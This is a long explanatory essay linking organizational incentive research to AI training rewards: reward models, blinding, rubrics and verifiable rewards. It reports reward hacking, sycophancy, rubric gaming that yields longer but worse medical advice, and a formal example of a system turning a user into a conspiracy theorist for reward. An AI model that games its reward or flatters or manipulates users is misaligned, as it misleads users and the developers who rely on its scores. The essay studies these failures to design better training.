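Teachers' exam marks did not predict how much their students learned. Estrada could observe only the applicants who were hired, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect, but the finding agrees with other research on teacher tests. On this evidence, the exam was little better than choosing applicants at random, and the union's choices were worse than random. The union's choices were worse than the exam's even among teachers who had also applied through the exam, so better applicants choosing the exam route does not explain the whole gap.

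Estrada argues that somebody selling a job gets the highest price from the applicant with the worst alternatives. Likewise, a retiring teacher helps the family most by giving the post to the relative with the poorest prospects. Even a rule with no accuracy can do better than evaluators like these, because it prevents them from picking the weakest candidates on purpose. Estrada reached the same overall conclusion in the published version, *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (2019).

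Mexico later made rule-based hiring of teachers compulsory. *Rule–based civil service* (Bedoya, de Hoyos and Estrada, 2023) found that the new teachers had higher cognitive skills than earlier hires, mainly because fewer came from the bottom of the range. According to the abstract, the improvement came from fewer discretionary hires and from the rule-based process becoming better at selecting for skill.

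The Mexican results are compatible with evidence that evaluators who have no job to sell can recognize good teachers. Estrada cites Jacob and Lefgren, who found that school principals are good at identifying the very best and very worst teachers, and Rockoff and Speroni, who found that subjective evaluations of new teachers in New York predicted their future students' results.

### Where judgement does better than the formula

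The case for discretion is strongest when the available measure misses much of the work. In *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) studied the bonuses of 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships. Many earned a bonus by formula, and some received a further bonus at their boss's discretion. Bosses used discretionary bonuses more where the formula was likely to mislead, either because a department was investing in things that pay off later, such as training or customer relationships, or because departments depended heavily on one another. They also used them more when the formula's target was hard to reach and missing it was costly, or when the dealership was making a loss.

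Discretionary bonuses worked better when the manager had been at the dealership longer, which the researchers took as a sign that discretion depends on trust. The person running a dealership also has good reason to reward the right people, since a bad decision costs the dealership money. The study is a survey of firms that chose their own bonus plans, so Powell's warning about such comparisons applies. It is better evidence about when employers use discretion than about how much they gain from it.

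Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) provide stronger evidence in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. They ran an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covering about 600 procurement officers who buy ordinary supplies for public offices. The officers choose what to buy and from whom, but a separate government monitor checks the paperwork and must approve the payments. Some officers received more authority over purchases and less interference from the monitor, some received bonuses for good performance, some received both, and the rest carried on as before.

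Giving officers more authority without bonuses lowered the prices they paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality. It helped most where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor did not cause delays.

The experiment moved authority from monitors to officers. The monitors had discretion too, and could use it to slow purchases down, so the results are not simply evidence for discretion over rules. The change succeeded where the monitors had been using their authority badly, and the benefit would presumably have been smaller if the officers had been more inclined to waste or steal the money. The officers were buying standard goods whose prices researchers could compare, so the study doesn't show how far the result extends to purchases that are harder to check.

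### A bank that went back to a formula

Discretion can also fail when nobody is trying to influence the evaluators, if they are careless or inconsistent. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003), in *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures*, studied a large bank that wanted to judge its branch managers on more than short-term financial results. The bank adopted a balanced scorecard, which combined financial measures with others such as customer satisfaction, and let superiors decide how much each measure counted toward a branch manager's bonus.

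The superiors put most of the weight on the financial measures anyway. They changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and considered things that were not on the scorecard. They also ignored some measures that predicted a branch's future financial performance and gave weight to others that predicted nothing useful. Branch managers complained about favoritism and said they did not know what would earn them a bonus. The bank eventually dropped the scorecard and paid bonuses by a formula based only on revenue.

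The superiors had better information than any formula, but their decisions did not follow it closely. The bank's change of plan doesn't prove that the formula worked better. The new plan based bonuses on revenue and gave no weight to the other items on the scorecard, including those that had predicted later results. Branch managers no longer had a reason to lobby their superiors over how bonuses were calculated, but they had a new reason to pursue revenue at the customer's expense. A measure that ranks branches accurately when little depends on it may become less accurate once it determines people's pay.

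## How each remedy translates to a training signal

Developers who train a policy model can change much the same things that firms change when they apply these remedies to people: what the evaluator sees, what counts toward the score, who gives the score, and how strongly training optimizes for it. They can also give the evaluator independent information, as Powell's firms do by hiring consultants.

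| Remedy in organizations | Counterpart in training | Term of Powell's formula it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the decision maker | Blinding: hide the user's opinion, or the model's claims about its own answer, from the evaluator | Weight on the signal |
| Change the criteria | Rubrics, and verifiable rewards where a program can check the outcome | Decisions not controlled |
| Move the boundaries of the firm | Independent raters, who did not write the prompt | Weight on the signal |
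| Weaken incentives | Weaker optimization against the score | Stake |
| Gather information independently | A reference answer or a search tool for the evaluator | Weight on the signal |

The boundaries row is the loosest match. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, Ownership Changes* argues that the prospect of layoffs creates extra influence costs in firms with several units, which helps explain why firms sell units that are doing badly. After a sale, head office no longer decides the unit's fate. An independent rater still decides the whole score, and using one removes only the rater's personal interest in hearing that their own message was right. Using an independent rater is closer to having a manager step aside when a relative applies for a job.

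Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make the case for weak incentives in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They show that a fixed wage can be best even when a firm has good measures of output, because strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw attention away from the rest. For example, paying teachers by test scores could lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. A developer could similarly use a strong training signal on questions with checkable answers and a weak one on questions of taste. But both signals would change the same policy model, so the separation would be less complete than between two employees.

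### Powell's four terms in training

Powell wrote about managers, so reading the formula's four terms in training terms is an interpretation.

Stake corresponds to β, the strength of the training. The weight on the signal is how much the score changes when an answer agrees with the user or claims to have checked a source. Disagreement is the distance between the answer that scores best and the answer the developer wants. It is zero if the user has correctly guessed Venus, because the answer that pleases the user is then also the right one.

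Leaving some decisions uncontrolled is harder to translate. Letting a manager make some of the decisions would literally correspond to letting the policy model score its own answers, which would end influence activity but make the training pointless. Developers can instead shrink the part of the score that depends on a judgement an answer could sway.

### What a bonus for agreement does to the odds

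Dividing the ideal training formula for agreeing answers by the same formula for corrections gives the odds, meaning the number of agreeing answers for each correction:

new odds of agreement = old odds × e^(β × score advantage of agreement)

Suppose the starting model corrects the user about Mercury three times for every time it agrees, so the odds of agreement are 1/3. If the reward model gives agreeing answers a bonus of 0.5 and β is 4, the exponent is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Multiplying the odds by e², about 7.4, raises them to about 2.5, so the share of answers that agree goes from 25% to about 71%. Developers often quote the weight on the drift penalty instead of β. That weight is 1/β, here 0.25, and the formula then divides the bonus by it.

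| Change to the training | Exponent | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 71% |
| Half the bonus | 1 | 48% |
| Half the training strength | 1 | 48% |
| No bonus | 0 | 25% |
| Corrections score 0.5 higher instead | −2 | 4% |

Perfect blinding that changed nothing else would remove the bonus and leave agreement at its starting level of 25%. Agreement would fall below that only if the score favored the correction, as a verifiable reward would.

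Halving the bonus for agreement and halving the training strength have the same effect on agreement, but weaker training also reduces improvements the developer wants. Suppose the reward model scores clear explanations 0.5 higher than muddled ones, and the starting model produces equal numbers of each. Training at β = 4 raises the share of clear explanations to 88%, but training at β = 2 raises it only to 73%. Halving the bonus while keeping β at 4 leaves the share at 88%.

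The strength of training also matters when answers of the same kind get different scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can make agreement more common under strong training, even if agreement scores lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing answers score −0.5, and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 1. At β = 1, agreement falls from 25% to about 21%. At β = 4, it rises to about 65%. A developer who tested only weak training would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

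### A reward that cannot change its mind

Managers who promise to ignore lobbying tend to break the promise. Developers can keep a similar promise more easily than most firms can, by freezing the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. The same function then scores every answer in the run, so no answer can change the criteria.

However, freezing the reward model commits the developer to whatever the raters rewarded. If they favored agreement, the frozen model rewards agreement throughout the run. Each refresh of the rating data also reopens the commitment. From the second weekly round on, Bai's raters were judging a policy model that earlier rounds had already pushed toward what pleased them. Developers have a good reason to refresh, since new ratings reveal mistakes the old reward model misses, but the manager who broke the promise about promotion also had a good reason.

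Developers who freeze the reward must also choose whose preferences to freeze, and from when. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob hates the first exposure and scores it −100. Afterwards he likes such content and scores each further exposure +100. A system trained on Bob's opinion at each moment gets the most reward by converting him if it has more than two steps. If the developers freeze Bob's original preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone.

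But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the frozen reward favors showing him conspiracies forever, even if he would otherwise have grown out of it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each could either lead to unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it did nothing in many settings. The examples are small formal models, so they prove that such cases are possible but don't show how common they are.

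### Raters who do not discount

Unlike Powell's manager, raters often fail to correct for influence, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to predict their uncorrected judgements. Most of the harm in training is therefore that the policy model learns to give wrong answers, whereas Powell's model counts only wasted effort. A false claim to have checked NASA's tables, for example, takes hardly any effort. The earlier calculation of when to close the door would have to count wrong answers instead of wasted effort.

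The developer can discount agreement for the raters by penalizing it in training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. When all agreeing answers get the same bonus, the penalty equals the bonus, so in the example above it is 0.5 and agreement stays at 25%. They did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the score and found that sycophancy fell when they used the result to pick the best of several answers.

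The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is easy for the planet question, but a developer who knew the answer to every question could score correctness directly. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit its errors.

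### No wage, no career and no intention

Seniority rules, flat pay scales and lifetime employment work by changing what employees stand to gain, but a policy model has no wage or career. Nor can it resign, as many of Houston Oil's managers did when Tenneco took over their company. Developers can therefore impose rigid rules without causing resignations, but they can't encourage good behavior by offering job security. Managers stop slanting focus groups when their time becomes too valuable, whereas the main limit on a policy model's influence is the training penalty for drifting from the starting model.

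The argument also doesn't require the policy model to intend anything, since selection by score is enough. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an "incentive" toward a behavior as a training signal that raises the behavior's probability. This changes how some remedies work. Hiding the evaluator's identity helped in China because graduates thought about whom to please. If a developer draws one of two evaluators at random for each answer, training follows the average of their scores, whether or not the policy model has any information about the draw. The method therefore helps only to the extent that the evaluators' biases cancel out. An answer the starting model never produces also stays at zero probability, however large its bonus, because selection acts only on answers the model produces.

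### What the economic models of alignment prove

Several papers compare training AI systems to the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose interests may differ. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that a model's objective can depart from its developers' true aims, as an employee's can from an employer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described the reward as an incomplete contract in 2019. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls that work mostly conceptual and instead treats the choice of reward as an optimization problem that a developer can solve.

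Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, departs further from feedback training by proposing to divide an AI system into modules that compete for resources, so that competition within the system discourages misbehavior. No proof or experiment supports the proposal, and Chai accepts that such a system could settle into bland answers that use little of any module's resources.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, do prove a theorem, adapted from Holmstrom and Milgrom. They assume that a model divides limited effort among several qualities of an answer as if it were maximizing a weighted sum:

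weight on a quality = λ × its weight in the score + (1 − λ) × its true importance

Here λ is the extent to which the score, rather than the developer's real aim, drives behavior. Suppose pleasantness and accuracy each have a true importance of 1, but the score measures only pleasantness, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The model then gives pleasantness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model puts 80% of its effort into pleasantness instead of 50%. By the theorem, with any such gap in the measures, unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should, and normally get less.

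Whether a measured quality gets too much effort depends on how its weighting compares with that of the other qualities. Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever the score weights it above its true importance, which is wrong as a general rule. For example, if three qualities are equally important and the score measures two of them, with weights of 1.2 and 3, then at λ = 0.5 the first gets 22% of the effort. That is less than the one-third it should get, although the score overweights it.

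The paper also predicts that distortion grows as developers give models more tools, because interactions between tools multiply faster than anyone can add checks. It rejects a single overall score as a solution because a score is only one number. But in the paper's model the developer's objective is also one number, so a score that matched it would cause no distortion. The paper conjectures that sufficiently capable models will start to degrade the evaluation itself. It contains no experiments.

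Agarwal and colleagues study two models, a solver that answers and an auditor that may check the answer. They assume that the solver gains something from a persuasive wrong answer, which they call its extra utility from misaligning. In the simplest version, neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone when:

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

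share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / (solver's reward for a good answer − its reward for a caught bad one)

Suppose the auditor earns 1 for a catch, loses 0.2 for each audit and loses another 0.6 for each false alarm. Half the answers are then good. If the solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer and loses 2 when the auditor catches it, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. Doubling the solver's loss to 4 halves the auditing and leaves the share of good answers at 50%. Removing the penalty for false alarms raises that share to 80%. In this model, penalizing the solver more only reduces auditing, and the share of good answers depends on how the developer rewards the auditor.

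This balance is not stable, so Agarwal and colleagues argue for changing rewards during training, which gives up part of the commitment a frozen reward provides. They tested the idea on a small, seven-billion-parameter coding model. After each of 80 rounds, a program chose among eight sets of rewards based on results on separate problems. Wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, including abstentions, compared with about 60% at the end of training with fixed rewards.

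On 400 new problems, the adaptive method again produced fewer wrong solutions than a fixed right-or-wrong reward, 57% against 84%. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the untrained model on the researchers' own measure of value. The researchers ran each method once. The rewards depended on whether the code passed tests, so the experiment doesn't show how adaptive rewards would perform when persuasive answers can mislead the raters.

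## Fixed rubrics and rule-based rewards

In AI training, the counterpart to a firm's fixed promotion rule is a rubric, a list of criteria that developers set before the evaluator sees the output. An evaluator who only checks whether a reply to the planet question names Venus cannot reward warmth the way a rater choosing the "more helpful" reply can.

Early rubrics left much to the rater's judgment. Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind presented in 2022, had separate rules for its conduct. According to Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, people annotated more than 14,000 conversations for it, and a second reward model learned to detect when an answer might break a given rule. Anthropic's constitutional AI, also from 2022, gave much of the rating to a language model, which compared answers using general written principles such as "choose the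 response that is less harmful". Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, point out that this leaves the model a great deal of discretion over what is harmful. Bai's raters had the same kind of discretion over the word "helpful", so such a principle moves the discretion from people to a model without reducing it.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues had seen raters fill such gaps themselves. Some raters who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favored those with an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting a habit like that often means collecting new ratings. The researchers instead wrote rules for how the policy model should respond to each kind of request and put them directly into the reward.

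Their example policy asks the model to comply with harmless requests, including ones that merely touch on a dangerous subject. The model should answer a criminal request with only a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. When someone asks for methods of self-harm, it should decline more gently and acknowledge the person's feelings.

In the researchers' experience, language models answer one specific question more accurately than they apply a whole policy. The researchers therefore split the policy into 21 propositions that are each true or false of a given answer, such as "the answer contains a short apology" and "the answer criticizes the user's morals". A grader model answers yes or no for each proposition. The reward uses the probability of "yes", so a borderline case might count as 0.6 instead of 1.

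Ranking rules then sort answers into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. To find the probability of each class, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define it and scale the results to add up to one. The probabilities of the propositions and classes are the features of the answer, 20 of them for a request that calls for a flat refusal, and they enter a weighted sum:

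total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The reward model in this formula had learned only from ratings of helpfulness, on data without unsafe requests.

The weights w also come from the written rules. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of different quality. If the prompt called for refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as moralizing, and one answer that did what the user asked. The ranking rules fix the order of the four, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights that make this penalty as small as possible:

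penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The penalty is zero once the better answer scores a full point higher. The weights are so few that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Raters' preferences affect the total only through the helpfulness score.

### One refusal scored by hand

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. One answer is "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." A second answer, which a model trained only on helpfulness actually gave, also declines, but adds that it doesn't want to provide information about dangerous weapons and would gladly help with something that doesn't threaten people's lives. The researchers marked this answer as a judgemental refusal. A third answer gives the instructions.

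We can score these by hand with the simple weights Mu and colleagues tried as an alternative to fitted ones: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. Suppose the grader estimates that the short refusal has a 0.98 probability of apologizing, 0.05 of adding anything further and 0.02 of being judgemental. An ideal refusal must apologize, add nothing further and not be judgemental, so the probability that this one is ideal is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.91. Another 0.02 goes to "unacceptable" and the remaining 0.07 to "acceptable". The rubric score is then 0.91 + 0.07/3 − 0.02/3 = 0.93.

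For the judgemental refusal, suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. It is ideal with a probability of only 0.03, acceptable with 0.27 and unacceptable with 0.7, so its rubric score is −0.11. Suppose also that the helpfulness model prefers longer and more forthcoming answers:

| Answer | Rubric score | Reward model's score | Total | Total with rubric weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
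| Short refusal | 0.93 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Judgemental refusal | −0.11 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Instructions | −1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −7.0 |

With the original weights, the instructions still score highest, because the rules are too weak to outweigh the reward model. Multiplying the weights by ten puts the answers in the right order. When Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized model with each set of weights, its refusals had the ideal style 2.9% of the time with the original weights, 67.5% with the larger ones and 76.7% with fitted ones. Hand-set weights also generally led to more refusals of harmless requests than fitted weights.

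### What the rules improved

The researchers then compared three versions of a large model, judging the answers themselves without knowing which version had written them. The test contained 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that called for a refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either one is low.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
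|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules had an F1 score 5.4 points higher than the model trained on human safety ratings, because the latter refused many harmless requests. It scored only 1.3 points higher than the model trained on helpfulness alone, without any safety training, and each F1 score has a standard error of 0.7 or more. The difference between those two models was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, where the grader judged 69% of answers safe after training on helpfulness alone, 96% with the rules and nearly 100% with human safety ratings.

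The human annotators also worked from detailed guidelines, so this comparison isn't between rules and free judgement. Much of the difference arose when a reward model had to learn the guidelines from their ratings, a step that rule-based rewards don't need. The first policy model trained on such a reward model refused every harmless request in the test, because only a third of the harmless prompts in the ratings included a refusal as a bad example. The researchers had to add such examples by hand before they could use this method as a baseline.

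The rules also depend on a grader that can apply them. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader's average accuracy was 44%, worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The next two sizes averaged 68% and 75%, and the largest, a model about the size of GPT-4, averaged 94%. The largest grader was 99.6% accurate on threatening language. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83%, on whether an answer was a complete and accurate response to the request, the proposition that most requires knowledge of the subject.

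### Rubrics for open-ended questions

Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays, because a good essay has no short list of required features. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the method to medicine and science by giving every question its own rubric. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

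A rubric of this kind for the planet question might require the answer to name Venus (essential), explain that the atmosphere traps heat (important), give the surface temperature (optional) and avoid treating closeness to the Sun as decisive (pitfall). The total weight is 2.9. "No, it's Venus" meets the first and last criteria and scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. A reply that also explains the atmosphere scores 0.90, and the reply that agrees about Mercury scores 0. A reply that agreed with a user who had guessed Venus would lose no points, but only because the rubric's writer already knew the answer.

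Gunjal and colleagues compared three ways of using a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, to train a small policy model:

- The judge reads only the question and the answer, and gives a rating from 1 to 10, known as a Likert scale.
- The judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the results.
- The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating.

The single rating with the rubric in view worked best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the Likert rating alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. Checking criteria one by one also improved on the untrained model, but the researchers found fixed weights brittle. A generic rubric applied to every question did worse because it missed what each question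 required.

In a further test on 1,000 of the clinical conversations, the researchers varied what the judge had to work with:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Likert rating | 23.9% |
| Likert rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

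Giving the judge the reference answer, without any rubric, produced nearly two-thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. HealthBench also favors this method because it scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids that problem.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether training against a rubric improves a model's answers or only its rubric score. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using the usual sum of the rubric criteria as the reward. They then scored it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. The coverage score used criteria for the detailed content of a good answer, as the training rubrics did. The appropriateness score used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training,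 such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in about 66% and 94% of comparisons. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

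Under a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points elsewhere. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, whereas a paraphrase that kept the meaning added about one. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about strong incentives for the measurable part of a job applies here too, except that the rubric includes both vital and trivial tasks and rewards them at similar rates.

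Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and blamed rubrics that fail to mention important mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the scores for each criterion. Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter, or changing the weights of the criteria, barely changed appropriateness. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same dataset, without any reward, scored 66.3, higher than the untrained model.

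Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers' repair is a protocol-level rubric, which they call ProRubric. It sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. Under this scheme:

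value of improving one criterion = group's share of the total weight × probability that the rest of the group holds

Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and three of them form a group that earns its 0.3 only if all three are met. In a plain sum, each criterion is worth 0.1. In the group, meeting one criterion adds an expected 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24 if the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05 if it meets one of them 90% of the time and the other 20%. An easy criterion is therefore worth less while the model still usually misses a hard one in the same group.

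| Reward in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating with the whole rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28 points lost, and removing its failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points. Because the groups' points are still added together, the model can gain by writing more, and its answers remained about three times as long as before training. In medicine, a judge that gave one rating after reading the whole rubric did just as well, which weakens the case for strict grouping there. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives at most 3.2. All of these scores came from model judges, not clinicians.

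*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device for AI agents that call software tools. Some criteria are non-negotiable, and breaking one penalizes a whole dimension of the score, such as safe tool use. Programs check nearly all the criteria. On one eight-billion-parameter model, the average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% under a simpler rule-based reward, while accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. On another model, the risk score fell only from 37.1% to 28.2%. These results compare whole reward schemes, so they don't isolate the effect of the non-negotiable criteria. Good scores on other dimensions can still offset a penalty.

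### When one criterion outweighs the rest

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Many systems score a criterion by how strongly the judge favors "yes" over "no", on an open-ended scale. A judge may strongly favor one answer on a clear criterion and only slightly favor one on a vague criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the average gap between its scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

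Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, and an unmet criterion scores 0. An answer that meets only the first totals 30. An answer that meets the second and third totals 20, so it ranks lower even though it meets more criteria.

With a small judge, Mistral-7B, giving every criterion the same gain reduced the share of answer groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Equalizing the gains magnified the scores of vague criteria, along with the errors in those scores.

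Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, then moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. If the range in the example ran from 0 to 15, the first answer would total 15 and the second 20, so the order would be right. On the same two datasets, the share of groups in the right order rose to 77.2% and 16.1%. A better judge, the larger model Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, ordering 84.9% and 37.0% of the groups correctly without any limit on scores.

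The method also improved training. On a benchmark of writing tasks, the small model scored 43.3 out of 100 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training with the limits. But the researchers define the right order of answers by how many criteria each one meets. Their method stops a judge's confidence from deciding which criterion counts most, but an answer can still make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting several trivial ones.

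### Weights that reward sycophancy

Rubric weights can also bring back the preferences that the rubric is meant to keep out. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. They had three smaller models rank possible answers using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings.

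The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The superiors at the bank with the balanced scorecard were similarly free to choose weights. Mu and colleagues avoided this freedom by fitting their weights to an order that the written rules had already set.

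An explicit rubric at least makes the problem visible, and a developer can change one weight without collecting new ratings. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the fitted sycophancy weight with penalties of increasing size, then trained each model on the highest-scoring answers. They asked the models to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for a type of text that was not in the training data. Some gap remained, partly because the judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score.

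For the sycophancy item, the judge compares the model's answer with new answers to the same question asked without the user's opinion, and scores how much the substance changes. The model therefore isn't penalized for agreeing with the user if it would have given the same answer anyway.

The researchers also tried sign constraints, which keep the weight on any desirable behavior at or above zero and the weight on any undesirable one at or below it. The rankings can then affect how much a behavior counts, but can't cause the score to reward an undesirable behavior or penalize a desirable one. Results were similar to those with unconstrained weights. All of these models learned by imitating the best answers from a fixed set, so the experiments don't show whether the penalties would still work under reinforcement learning, which gives a model far more opportunity to exploit a flawed score.

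### Who writes the rubric and who interprets it

A rubric moves some discretion from whoever applies it to the person or model that writes it. The writer is harder to influence, because they finish the rubric before seeing the answers it will score. But the writer can still be biased or ignorant of the subject. In the clinical test above, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people, and rubrics it wrote without reference answers did worse.

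Some questions are too vague for anyone to write a good rubric. In an example from *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model narrowed a vague question about safe testosterone levels in men by adding a specific medical guideline. The rubric then required answers to quote a figure from that guideline. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the reward did not distinguish between them. The researchers then had the model rewrite the question around facts that a good answer should contain. After that, 10 of 13 criteria separated some answers from others.

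The wording of a criterion determines how much judgement it leaves to the person or model applying it. Zhang and colleagues contrast "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" with a criterion that asks for a scientifically accurate explanation. A judge can apply the first by looking for a statement, but has to know the science to apply the second. Four model judges agreed with a reference judge more closely on criteria of the first kind, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.72 against 0.61. The comparison is weak because only 59 of the 5,386 judgements concerned criteria of the second kind.

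The judges also differed in how strictly they applied the same criteria. On 100 judgements that people had checked, one judge wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while another wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. A developer who chooses a judge therefore also chooses how strictly the rubric is applied. The checkers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

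Training can take advantage of this remaining discretion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also applied the physicians' criteria using a judge from the same model family as the one that supplied the training reward. Before training, on about a quarter of the criteria, this judge passed answers that the independent judge failed. That share rose to nearly half after training, although the wording of the criteria was the same.

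## Rewards from outcomes that can be checked

Even with a precise rubric, somebody has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion. For some tasks a program can do this, by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct answer or by running tests on code the model has written. Developers call the score a verifiable reward, and it leaves the evaluator no discretion. On the planet question, every reply whose final answer is Mercury scores 0, no matter how warmly it agrees with the user or what it claims about NASA.

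In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.5 for agreement at β = 4 raised the share of agreeing answers from 25% to 71%. At the same β, a verifiable reward of 1 for naming Venus would instead lower that share to under 1%.

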